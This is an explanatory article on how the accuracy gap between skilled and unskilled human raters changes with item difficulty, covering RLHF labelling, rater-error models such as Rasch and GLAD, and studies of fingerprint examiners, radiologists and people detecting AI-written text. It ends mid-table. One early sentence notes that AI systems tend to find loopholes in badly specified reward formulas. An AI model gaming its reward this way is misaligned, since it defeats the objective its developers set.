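# How the gap between skilled and unskilled human raters depends on task difficulty, and what it means for training labels

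## How human judgements become training labels

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have judged. These raters may be paid contractors or volunteers. A rater looks at an item, such as an image, a factual claim or a pair of chatbot answers, and records a judgement, which becomes the item's label. Developers train a system to reproduce the labels, or to produce the kind of output that the labels favour. Raters differ in skill, meaning how well they can judge when they try. How much worse a less skilled rater's labels are seems to depend heavily on the item.

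Suppose a skilled rater is right on 99% of easy items and 84% of hard ones, while an unskilled rater is right on 97% and 60%. The skill gap, which is the difference in their accuracy on the same items, grows from 2 percentage points on easy items to 24 on hard ones. It would be hard to tell the two raters apart from their work on easy items alone. The gap in percentage points matters for training data because it gives the number of extra wrong labels the unskilled rater adds, which is 20 per thousand easy items and 240 per thousand hard ones. The ratio of their error rates changes less, as the unskilled rater makes three times as many errors as the skilled one on easy items and two and a half times as many on hard ones.

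Researchers have sometimes assumed that the gap between skilled and unskilled raters widens as tasks get harder. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues ran a simulation that assumed good labellers were right on 95% of hard images and bad ones on 54%, while both were right on every easy image. Some real data sets show no widening, and the gap has to close again on items that nobody can judge, because everyone is guessing. How general the pattern is has yet to be measured, and the answer matters most where human judgement is the only guide a system has.

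### From a prompt to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case of human judgements becoming training labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward that an engineer has defined in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes RLHF as taking the objective from people's judgements instead. Engineers do this because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary, and systems tend to find loopholes in bad formulas.

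Suppose a language model is asked to summarise a long forum post about a loan between two sisters, and it writes two summaries. Summary A is dry but accurate. Summary B reads more smoothly but names the wrong sister as the borrower. A rater reads the post and both summaries, then picks one. This choice, called a preference comparison, is the training label.

Developers ask raters to choose between answers rather than mark each one out of ten because marks can be inconsistent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried marks first in an early OpenAI project, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, and scores drifted as raters got used to the model's changing output. Many labelling interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers mostly discard that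 detail and keep only which answer won, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If several raters judged the same pair, developers may also merge their choices, for example by majority vote.

The labels then go into a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

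P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, P is one half. A lead of 1 for A makes P about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. The formula comes from assigning each answer a positive strength and assuming that A's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. If each strength is written as exp(r), dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by A's strength gives the formula above.

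Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If A leads by 2 and the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.13. If the rater chose B, it is about 2.13, and training moves the two scores closer together. A mistaken label therefore has the strongest effect on pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly by the widest margin. The formula does not account for who the rater was or how hard the comparison was.

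In the last step, the language model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A small set of labels guides training on a much larger set of answers at this stage. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human judgements and trained on 2 million sampled answers, more than thirty for each judgement. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but they rely on the same labels.

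This process tends to produce hard items because the two answers are often alike. Both usually come from the same model, or from close relatives of it, since training works better on comparisons of the model's own output. Machines also now do part of the labelling. Lambert reports that AI-written data dominates wherever models are more reliable than people, while human judgement remains essential at the limits of what models can do. If so, human labelling is probably shifting towards the items where rater skill matters most.

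### Accuracy against agreement, skill against effort

Accuracy is how often a rater is right, and agreement is how often raters give the same label. Developers often report agreement because they can compute it without knowing any answers, but it doesn't measure accuracy. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement statistics, that agreement shows reliability, meaning that raters apply a scheme consistently, but not validity, meaning that the scheme captures the right thing. Raters can agree because the guidelines are too crude, or disagree because the items really are ambiguous.

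The running example shows that raters' agreement can differ widely from their accuracy. Suppose each item has two possible labels and raters make their mistakes independently. Two unskilled raters on hard items, each right 60% of the time, will agree on 52% of them, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Two skilled raters, each right 84% of the time, will agree on 73%. If the two unskilled raters instead use the same shortcut, such as picking the smoother summary, they will agree every time and still be wrong on 40% of the items.

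In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of forum posts and 84% of news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers concluded that some raters were checking for copying, which is quick, instead of judging quality, so the strong preference came partly from raters answering an easier question than the one intended.

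A rater who could have labelled an item correctly can also get it wrong by not trying. Effort is how often a rater tries. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the rater as either judging each item carefully or choosing a label at random. Payment alone does not ensure careful judgement, so *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) ties bonuses to questions with known answers.

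Low effort can look like low skill on hard items. A skilled rater who tries on only 30% of items and flips a coin on the rest will be right on about 60% of hard items, the same as an unskilled rater who always tries. On easy items, the same skilled rater will be right only about 65% of the time, while the unskilled rater will be right 97% of the time. So a rater who does badly on easy items is probably making too little effort, while one who does badly only on hard items probably lacks skill.

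That inference fails if raters give up selectively when the work gets hard. They may have reason to, because a flat fee per item rewards speed and difficult items take longer. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark for which people scored the physical realism of AI-generated videos, offers mildly reassuring evidence. Raters spent the longest on the hardest videos and did not skip them more often. A few did become more likely to give identical scores on every dimension, a sign of low effort. But *PhyGround* had already removed the raters who did this most blatantly, so the result describes only screened raters. Longer viewing is also only indirect evidence of careful thought.

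### Three ways to define difficulty

The simplest definition of a hard item is one that a large share of raters get wrong. Using this definition requires knowing the correct answer, and whether an item counts as hard depends on who the raters are. In the running example, unskilled raters would get the hard item wrong 40% of the time, while an even mix of skilled and unskilled raters would get it wrong 28% of the time.

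A statistical model can try to remove that dependence. Whitehill and colleagues give each item a difficulty score and estimate it together with each rater's skill and the most probable correct label, using only the raters' labels. In their model, every well-meaning rater is always right at zero difficulty, and even the best rater's accuracy falls toward 50% as difficulty grows without limit.

A preference comparison is also harder when the margin, the difference in true quality between the two answers, is small. Nobody observes true quality, so developers estimate the margin from stand-ins such as rater scores. If raters scored one answer 5 and the other 2, the estimated margin is 3.

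These definitions often pick out the same items, but not always:

- On a misleading item, one that unskilled raters get wrong more often than a coin toss would, the error rate is high. Yet if nine raters in ten make the same mistake, a model fitted to labels alone will probably take the majority's answer as correct and rate the item as easy.
- A large margin can be hard to see. Of two long proofs, one may be sound and the other worthless because of a single faulty step, and most raters will miss the step.
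- A small margin can still produce near-unanimous labels, if the two answers are equally good and raters simply favour the longer one.

A mistake also does more harm when the margin is large. Choosing the slightly worse of two good summaries does little harm, but choosing the worthless proof teaches the reward model something false. Both mistakes count equally in an error rate.

Many projects use disagreement between raters as a substitute for difficulty, as *PhyGround* did when it sorted its videos, but this is risky. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) studied crowd workers who marked the patients, treatments and outcomes described in medical abstracts. It scored the difficulty of its training sentences by comparing the workers' labels with a predictive model's. That score had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34 with the workers' agreement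 with one another, so either measure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. The exact figure deserves some caution because the model stood in for experts, but the two measures are clearly not interchangeable.

### What "right" means

Accuracy, skill and the simplest definition of difficulty all depend on there being a right answer. In labelling work, that can be a fact someone can check, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or whatever answer the researchers who wrote the instructions would have given. Some comparisons are matters of preference, such as between a cheerful and a neutral tone, and have no correct answer. Ziegler and colleagues said that their comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially for similar pairs; even the researchers, choosing the best of four answers, agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. The winning answer in a comparison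 may also be wrong, but less wrong than the other.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts these cases by the rater's role. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers don't have time to judge. Under *evidence*, they supply independent information, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they decide how the system ought to behave, as representatives of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT project was largely a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Testing raters against the designers' answers makes sense under extension but not under authority, where a rater who disagrees with the designers may be doing what the role requires.

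Whether a skill gap exists depends on how we model the way raters produce labels. The usual assumption in preference training, which Liu, Wang and colleagues spell out, is that each label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 60% of people prefer answer A, then careful raters will choose B 40% of the time without making an error. Unskilled raters could produce the same 60–40 split on a hard item that has a correct answer, so the labels alone are not enough to tell which situation produced them.

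A gap in skill between raters is well defined only if there is a standard of correctness outside the labels. Checkable facts provide such a standard. The designers' intentions do too, but skill then means predicting what the designers want, and a rater with excellent independent judgement may score badly. A rater asked to predict what most people find offensive can also be right or wrong. A rater who only reports a personal preference cannot be unskilled, though they may be careless or unrepresentative of the public.

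Real comparisons mix these kinds of questions. A rater choosing between the two summaries of the sisters' loan has to weigh accuracy against style, and the label records only which summary the rater chose. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgements on separate qualities. Skilled and unskilled raters can differ in accuracy about which sister owes the money, but not about whether the dry summary is more pleasant to read.

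## Why the skill gap widens and then closes as items get harder

When an item has a right answer, the chance that a rater gives it depends on the rater's skill and the item's difficulty. Statisticians have proposed several formulas for that chance. Most come from school testing and medical diagnosis, and researchers later applied them to labelling. The formulas combine skill and difficulty in different ways, so the difficulty at which the skill gap is widest depends on the formula.

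### Error rates without difficulty

The best-known model of rater error leaves out item difficulty. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record, even when nobody knows the true response. Their model gives each rater a table whose rows are the possible true answers and whose columns are the labels the rater might record. Each cell holds the probability that the rater records that label when that answer is true. With two labels, two numbers determine the whole table. A dentist, for instance, might spot 70% of decayed teeth and correctly clear 95% of healthy ones.

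Unlike a single accuracy figure, the table shows which mistakes a rater tends to make. This dentist leans towards calling teeth healthy. But the table applies the same error rates to every item with the same true answer, so a faint shadow on an X-ray counts as no harder to spot than an obvious cavity. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Regularized Minimax Conditional Entropy for Crowdsourcing*, object that a rater is more likely to mislabel a difficult item than an easy one.

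In the running example, suppose that half the items are easy and half are hard, and that each rater is equally accurate on both labels. The skilled rater's table would show 91.5% accuracy and the unskilled rater's 78.5%. The model therefore gives a gap of 13 points on every item, when the actual gap is 2 points on easy items and 24 on hard ones. A developer who relied on the model would overpay for skill on easy items and underpay for it on hard ones.

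### The Rasch model and the running example

People who design exams have long had to deal with questions of unequal difficulty. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, measured on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the rater's ability and the item's difficulty in place of the two answers' scores. A rater whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time.

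The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for the scores of answers, so we can set the unskilled rater's ability to 0 and the skilled rater's to 1.25. The easy item then has a difficulty of −3.4 and the hard item a difficulty of −0.4. On the easy item, the unskilled rater's ability exceeds the difficulty by 3.4, which gives 97% accuracy, and the skilled rater's exceeds it by 4.65, which gives 99%. On the hard item, the differences are 0.4 and 1.65, which give 60% and 84%. These four accuracies match the running example, and each rater's ability is the same on both items.

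In the Rasch model, the odds of a correct label are exp(ability − difficulty), so the skilled rater's odds are always exp(1.25), or about 3.5, times the unskilled rater's. On the easy item, the unskilled rater's odds are 30 to 1 and the skilled rater's are 105 to 1. On the hard item, they are 1.5 to 1 and 5.2 to 1. The ratio is the same for both items, but a rater with odds of 30 to 1 is already right 97% of the time, so greater skill can add at most three percentage points.

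The gap is roughly the slope of the curve multiplied by the difference in ability. The slope is P × (1 − P), which is 0.02 when P is 98% and 0.20 when P is 72%. With an ability difference of 1.25, the estimated gaps are about 2.5 and 25 points, close to the exact figures. A fixed difference in ability therefore changes accuracy most when raters are near 50% accuracy, and almost not at all when they are near 100%.

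A constant ratio of odds also means that one rater's measured advantage over another doesn't depend on which items they labeled. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a principle of good measurement and build their model to satisfy it. It is a strong assumption, because real raters might differ a lot on medical items and hardly at all on legal ones, and a single ability score can't represent that.

### Guessing puts a floor under accuracy

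In the Rasch model, the gap between the two raters is widest when an item's difficulty is halfway between their abilities, at 0.625. There the skilled rater is right 65% of the time and the unskilled rater 35%, a gap of 30 points. At a difficulty of 3, they are right 15% and 5% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The gap continues to close as items get harder because both raters' accuracy approaches zero.

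Accuracy near zero makes sense for a question such as "what is the square root of 5,329?", where someone who has no idea will almost never guess the answer. It makes less sense for a choice between two labels, because random guessing is right about half the time. A rater who is wrong 95% of the time must be picking up something about the item, since reversing every label would make that rater right 95% of the time.

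The three-parameter model, another tool from exam design, adds a floor:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance of a correct guess, which would be one half on an item with two equally tempting labels and one quarter on an item with four. The item's discrimination, a, controls how sharply success rises with ability. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) combines this formula with Dawid and Skene's separate accuracies for positive and negative items.

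One way to read the formula is that raters either work out the answer or guess. If c is one half, a skilled rater who is right on 84% of hard items works out 68% and guesses correctly on half of the remaining 32%. An unskilled rater who is right on 60% works out only 20%. The gap in what they can work out is 48 points, but guessing reduces the gap in their accuracy to 24 points.

The floor also limits the size of the accuracy gap. With c at one half and a at 1, an ability difference of 1.25 produces a gap of at most 15 points. The running example can still fit this model, but only if the hard item has nearly twice the discrimination of the easy one. So the four figures alone don't determine whether there is a floor or how far apart the two raters' abilities are.

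Some versions also add a ceiling below 100%, which *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) explains as an allowance for accidental mistakes by able people. Even without this ceiling, the gap narrows on easy items because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

### GLAD and the hump

The model by Whitehill and colleagues, which they named GLAD, multiplies skill and easiness instead of subtracting difficulty from skill:

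P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × β))

Here α is the rater's expertise and 1/β is the item's difficulty, so a larger β means an easier item. We can read the formula as a model of noisy measurement. Suppose each item carries a signal of strength β pointing to the right answer, and raters perceive this signal plus a random error, which is smaller for raters with a larger α. A rater labels the item correctly unless the error outweighs the signal. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, this model gives exactly the GLAD formula.

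Take a skilled rater with α = 2 and an unskilled one with α = 0.5:

| β (lower is harder) | Skilled rater | Unskilled rater | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| 6 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81.8% | 18.0 |
| 1.4 | 94.3% | 66.8% | 27.4 |
| 0.2 | 59.9% | 52.5% | 7.4 |

The gap between skilled and unskilled raters is widest on items of intermediate difficulty, and for this pair of raters it peaks very close to β = 1.4. On easy items, the signal is strong enough that even an unskilled rater's large errors rarely outweigh it. On the hardest items, there is almost no signal, so a skilled rater's smaller errors don't help much.

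The difficulty at which the gap peaks depends on the raters' expertise. If both raters were twice as expert, with α at 4 and 1, the largest gap would be the same size but would occur at β = 0.7, on items twice as difficult. Two specialists may therefore differ most on items that leave ordinary raters close to guessing, and a test that separates good crowd workers from bad ones may be too easy to do the same for specialists.

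"Difficulty" means something different in GLAD than in the Rasch model. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a harder Rasch item shifts the whole curve, so raters need more ability to reach 50%. A harder GLAD item only flattens the curve, which always passes through 50% at zero expertise. In exam design terms, GLAD's β is closer to discrimination than to difficulty.

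GLAD also violates Zhou and colleagues' principle, because the comparison between two raters depends on the item. For the pair in the table, the skilled rater's odds of being right are about 8,100 times the unskilled rater's at β = 6, but 1.35 times at β = 0.2.

GLAD alone cannot reproduce the running example. In GLAD, the skilled rater's log-odds of being correct are a fixed multiple of the unskilled rater's. Accuracies of 84% and 60% on the hard item make that multiple about 4.1. On an easy item that the unskilled rater gets right 97% of the time, the skilled rater would then make less than one mistake in a million, rather than the one in a hundred in the example. Either skill works more as it does in the Rasch model, or the skilled rater's mistakes on easy items have some other cause.

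### Comparing two answers

The usual model of preference comparisons turns out to be GLAD under another name. Liu and colleagues, in their paper on rewarding raters for answering known questions correctly, add a rater-specific number θ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(better answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ × margin))

The margin takes the place of β, and θ takes the place of α. Researchers often call 1/θ the rater's temperature, because in physics heat makes particles move more randomly. At θ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and at θ = 0 the rater chooses at random. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) uses the same idea to decide which of several people to consult. In its model, a person is more likely to pick the better item if that person is more "rational" (has a higher θ) or if the margin between the two items is larger.

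In the rater model in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling a rater's temperature has the same effect as halving every margin, so a rater who labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time would now do so only 75% of the time. A less skilled rater therefore behaves like a skilled rater looking at answers that are closer together.

The labels depend only on the product of θ and the margin, so they cannot determine the scale of either. Doubling every margin and halving every θ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), which estimates answer scores and rater competence together, therefore holds the spread of the scores at a standard size and rescales the competences to match.

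The skill gap also widens and then closes for comparisons as the margin shrinks. With θ at 2 and 0.5, margins of 6, 1.4 and 0.2 give the same accuracies as in the table. Errors on the hardest comparisons matter less, because a mistake on a tiny margin does little harm. But a factual item with a β near zero still has a right answer. Raters will get it wrong half the time, and paying for more skilled ones won't help unless they also have better evidence.

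The formula overestimates accuracy when a margin is large but hard to see, as with the proof whose one faulty step most raters miss, because it puts any reasonably competent rater close to 100%. Covering such cases would require a separate term for how visible the margin is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers let a rater's expertise vary with context. That would help if the faulty step were in a field that only some raters knew.

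### Careless raters fail on easy items

Liu and colleagues also give a formula for a rater who judges an item properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(correct) = θ × p + (1 − θ) / 2

A skilled rater with θ = 0.6 will be right on 79% of easy items instead of 99%, and on 70% of hard items instead of 84%. The loss is (1 − θ) × (p − ½), where p is the rater's accuracy when trying. It shrinks as items get harder and vanishes on items that nobody can judge, where trying is no more accurate than guessing.

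Liu and colleagues use θ for a rater's commitment in both formulas, but the errors fall in different places. The table below compares four raters. The third rater's log-odds are the skilled rater's, scaled down by the temperature formula with θ = 0.6.

| Rater | Easy item | Hard item | Points lost, easy | Points lost, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and careful | 99% | 84% | – | – |
| Unskilled and careful | 97% | 60% | 2 | 24 |
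| Temperature formula, θ = 0.6 | 94% | 73% | 5 | 11 |
| Coin-toss formula, θ = 0.6 | 79% | 70% | 20 | 14 |

The careless expert is much worse than the unskilled rater on easy items but better on hard ones, so a developer who ranked raters only on easy items would put these two in the wrong order for hard items.

*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that tests learning methods on simulated human judgements, includes both kinds of error. One setting controls how sensitive the simulated person is to the difference between two options, and another controls the chance of a plain mistake, which reverses the choice. Because a coin toss gives the wrong answer half the time, tossing a coin on 40% of items has the same effect on accuracy as reversing 20% of the labels.

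Psychologists who study perception met this problem long before AI developers did. In a typical experiment, a person must say which of two intervals contained a faint light or sound. People sometimes blink or lose concentration, and *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* treats those lapses as the coin-toss formula does, with 50% accuracy on the affected trials. Lapses compress the accuracy curve towards 50%, so however easy the task becomes, accuracy levels off below 100% by half the lapse rate. According to *Psychophysical measurements in children*, a person who lapses on 5% of trials will level off at 97.5%, and researchers can estimate the lapse rate by including some very easy trials.

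The trials have to be very easy, though. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* warns that if the easiest items in a test are not easy enough, mistakes on them may also come from low sensitivity. For example, the unskilled rater scores 97% on the easy item, but so would an otherwise perfect judge who tossed a coin on 6% of items. An item with a Rasch difficulty 3 units lower would distinguish them, because the unskilled rater would be right 99.8% of the time, while the lapsing judge would stay at 97%.

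Lapses can also reconcile GLAD with the running example. If both raters toss a coin on 2% of items and otherwise follow GLAD, the formula can match all four figures. The skilled rater's 1% error rate on easy items then comes entirely from lapses. The Rasch model fits the same figures without lapses, so we can't tell which model is right from accuracy on one easy and one hard item. The choice matters for still harder items, where the unskilled rater's accuracy falls towards 50% under GLAD but below 50% under the Rasch model.

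This assumes that θ is the same for every item. A skilled rater who gives up only on hard items can still be mistaken for an unskilled one.

### Misleading items

The hard items discussed so far mostly gave raters too little information, but other items are hard because the worse answer looks better. In the example of the sisters' loan, the summary that named the wrong borrower also read more smoothly. Suppose the accurate summary has a true lead of 1, but an unskilled rater gives the other summary 1.5 for its smoothness. The accurate summary then trails by 0.5 for that rater, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 38% chance of being chosen. A skilled rater who ignores smoothness will choose it 73% of the time.

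On such an item, greater consistency makes the unskilled rater less accurate. If the rater's θ rose from 1 to 2, the chance of choosing the accurate summary would fall to 27%. The gap between the raters also stays open as long as the skilled rater can resist the appeal of the inaccurate summary. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* cites several studies in which preference labels gave too little weight to factual accuracy and too much to surface features, so items like this are probably not rare in preference data.

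The models differ in whether they can represent a misleading item at all:

- **Rasch** can. Accuracy falls below 50% whenever difficulty exceeds ability. But the model cannot represent an item that leaves both raters at 50%, because their odds must always differ by the same factor.
- **The three-parameter model** can, but only down to its floor. If c is one half, accuracy never drops below 50%. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the assumption that c is around 0.2, which leaves plenty of room.
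- **GLAD and the temperature formula** cannot, for any rater with positive expertise. They do allow negative expertise, for someone who is malicious or has misunderstood the instructions. Such a rater does worst on the easiest items, which is the opposite of being misled by a tricky one.
- **Dawid and Skene's tables** allow a rater to be wrong most of the time about a whole class of items, but not about one item within it.

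Zhou and colleagues designed their model partly for this problem. They add a second table, specific to the item, that records how strongly that item leads raters in general towards each label. If almost everyone mistakes one photograph of a husky for a wolf, the model can use the item's table to account for the mistake without treating all the raters as bad at identifying dogs.

The result of the coin-toss formula depends on p, the accuracy of a rater who is trying. If p is below 50%, carelessness raises accuracy. For example, an unskilled rater who would get 35% of misleading items right with full effort will get 41% right if they toss a coin for 40% of the items.

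## Measured gaps where the right answer is known

In all the models in the previous section, skill should matter little on easy items, but the models differ on where the gap peaks and how it closes. A study can test them properly only if skilled and unskilled raters judge the same items, the researchers know the right answers, and difficulty is defined without using those raters' mistakes. Few studies meet all three conditions. Some of the best concern fingerprints, because researchers can collect the prints themselves and know whose finger made each one.

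### Fingerprint examiners and novices

Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, compared 37 qualified police examiners with 37 undergraduates. Each person judged whether the prints in 36 pairs matched. Each pair had a simulated crime-scene print and a clean inked one. Twelve pairs came from the same finger, and twelve combined prints from different people at random. For the other twelve, the researchers picked a close lookalike from someone else by searching Australia's national fingerprint database, so the difficulty was set by a search algorithm.

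The examiners correctly rejected every random pair and 99.3% of the lookalikes, and recognised 92.1% of the matches. The students rejected only 44.8% of the lookalikes, a gap of 54.5 points. The article's test statistics imply gaps of roughly 16 to 28 points on random pairs and 10 to 18 on matches. The gap was therefore two to three times as large on lookalikes as on random pairs.

Even on random pairs, the gap was far more than the 2 points in the running example. The students took part for course credit, so low effort may explain some of their mistakes on pairs that no examiner got wrong. Examiners also did slightly better on lookalikes than on matches, while students did much worse on lookalikes. The Rasch model can't represent this reversal, because in that model an item that is harder for one rater is harder for everyone.

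Part of the contrast comes from which mistake each group prefers. Examiners lean towards answering "different", which may let a guilty person go but protects innocent ones. Someone who always answered "different" would correctly reject every lookalike without any skill. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so that giving one answer every time scores only 50%.

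In Robson and colleagues' own experiment, 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age, gender and education judged very difficult fingerprint pairs from real case files. The examiners were right on 82.7% and the novices on 58.8%, almost the same as the 84% and 60% in the running example. Robson and colleagues also describe a set of easier commercial proficiency tests. Examiners did extremely well on these, but people with no formal experience of fingerprints could solve many of the same cases.

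The gap should close again when the task becomes hard enough. In *The Nature of Expertise in Fingerprint Matching*, Thompson and Tangen (2014) limited the information available to examiners and novices (students) in several ways. In one experiment, the first print disappeared five seconds before the second appeared. In another, people studied 50 prints, solved word puzzles for five minutes, and then tried to identify which prints in a new set came from the same fingers. The table gives examiners' accuracy first and novices' second.

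| Task | Matching prints | Non-matching prints | Overall gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard pairs, side by side (Robson and colleagues) | 76.9% / 70.3% | 88.2% / 47.9% | 23.9 |
| Five seconds between prints (Thompson and Tangen) | 54.2% / 61.5% | 81.6% / 45.5% | 14.4 |
| Five minutes between study and test (Thompson and Tangen) | 33.3% / 52.4% | 75.1% / 52.4% | 1.8 |

In the five-minute test, both groups scored close to chance, and the gap between them was too small to distinguish from zero. Counting only the non-matching prints would have given a gap of 23 points, because the examiners answered "no" so often. It may still be possible for people to judge these items. Examiners normally compare prints side by side, so they may never have developed a memory for them.

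A third experiment gives cleaner evidence because it varied only the viewing time, using the same set of pairs. Twenty examiners and twenty students saw pairs for either 2 or 60 seconds. The longer time raised examiners' accuracy by 19.5 points and students' by 6.8. The gap between the groups averaged 22.4 points across the two times, so it must have been about 16 points at 2 seconds and 29 at 60. Shortening the viewing time made the task harder and narrowed the gap, as the models predict when unskilled raters are already near chance.

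This skill takes a long time to acquire. In *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans*, Thompson, Tangen and Searston (2014) report that trainees with an average of 3.5 years' experience were about as accurate as examiners with 17.5 years. New trainees, who had taken a five-week course or worked for six months, were more cautious than novices but no better at telling matches from lookalikes. Their caution would have made them look more skilled than novices on a test made up mostly of lookalikes.

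### Medical images and diagnoses

Medical studies often compare experienced and inexperienced readers, but less often on items that clearly differ in difficulty. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* made that comparison. Its readers were right on 76.2% of normal images and 52.2% of abnormal ones. In its regression model, each step up through three levels of expertise added about 4 percentage points of accuracy on normal images and 6 on abnormal ones. The skill gap was therefore slightly wider on the harder images, but the confidence interval for the difference between the two gains started at zero.

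*Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, a brain-imaging study, found that the accuracy gap between gastroenterologists and second-year medical students did not differ detectably between easy and hard cases. The gastroenterologists diagnosed 77% of cases correctly and the students 62%. Accuracy across both groups was 77% on easy cases and 61% on hard ones.

This is weaker evidence against the pattern than it looks, because the easy cases were not very easy. Under the Rasch model, a 15-point average gap at these accuracies would be about 13 points on easy cases and 17 on hard ones. The study could not detect a 4-point difference, because it had only a few dozen scores (36 degrees of freedom) and the students' scores had a standard deviation of 22 points.

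Comparisons can also mislead if the groups judge different items. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, three senior residents and a radiologist were right on 73% of their cases, and seven medical students were right on 36% of theirs. The experts had harder cases, so the gap would probably have been larger than 37 points if both groups had judged the same images.

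Readers whose training differs less may show no clear gap. *Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4o Compared to Radiology Residents* tested six residents at different stages of training on 45 emergency scans. Case difficulty had a large effect on accuracy, but the differences between readers were not statistically significant. Because the study had only six readers, all still in training, it provides little evidence about how residents would compare with senior specialists or untrained people.

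### Bumblebees and newts

Species identification is one of the clearest cases where experts can have little or no advantage. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2016) showed people pairs of bumblebee pictures from field guides and asked whether both showed the same species. Experts and non-experts had similar accuracy, below 60% overall. The experts were more consistent when they saw the same pictures again, and more reluctant to commit to an answer.

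The most likely explanation is that the pictures did not contain enough information for even someone who knew bumblebees well to do much better than guess. The experts' consistency shows a limit of using repeated items to check raters, since a rater can give the same answer every time without being any more accurate.

Reluctance to answer also makes the gap hard to measure, because whether skilled raters appear better or worse can depend on how researchers treat undecided answers. Robson and colleagues discuss a handwriting study in which professional examiners were right on 73% of samples, wrong on 4% and undecided on 23%. Novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and undecided on 8%. The novices were right on 7 percentage points more of the samples, but they made three times as many mistakes. When they gave a definite answer, the examiners were right 95% of the time and the novices 87%.

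Qualifications may not predict accuracy either. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018) asked people licensed to survey great crested newts to sort and name newts in online photographs. All of them identified the native species, but they agreed little with one another, and the more experienced surveyors were no more accurate. A developer would probably not have got more accurate labels on this task by paying extra for years of experience.

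### Who can recognise AI-written text

A few people are very good at telling AI-written text from human writing, but most are close to guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites accuracies of 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% for poems.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked nine freelancers to judge whether each of the same 60 articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were human-written and half came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, so their overall accuracy was about 52%, close to chance. The other five often used the models for writing, and their accuracy was about 95%. The gap between the groups was about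 42 points, even though this was the easiest set of articles in the study.

The non-experts were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4. But the non-experts often relied on the wrong clues, for example by treating any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experts knew which words and phrases the models overused.

Only the five experts went on to four more sets of 60 articles, so the study can't show how the gap between experts and non-experts changed with difficulty. It does show a gap among the experts, and the table compares one of them, Annotator 3, with the average of the other four.

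| Source of the AI articles | Annotator 3 | Other four experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 96% |
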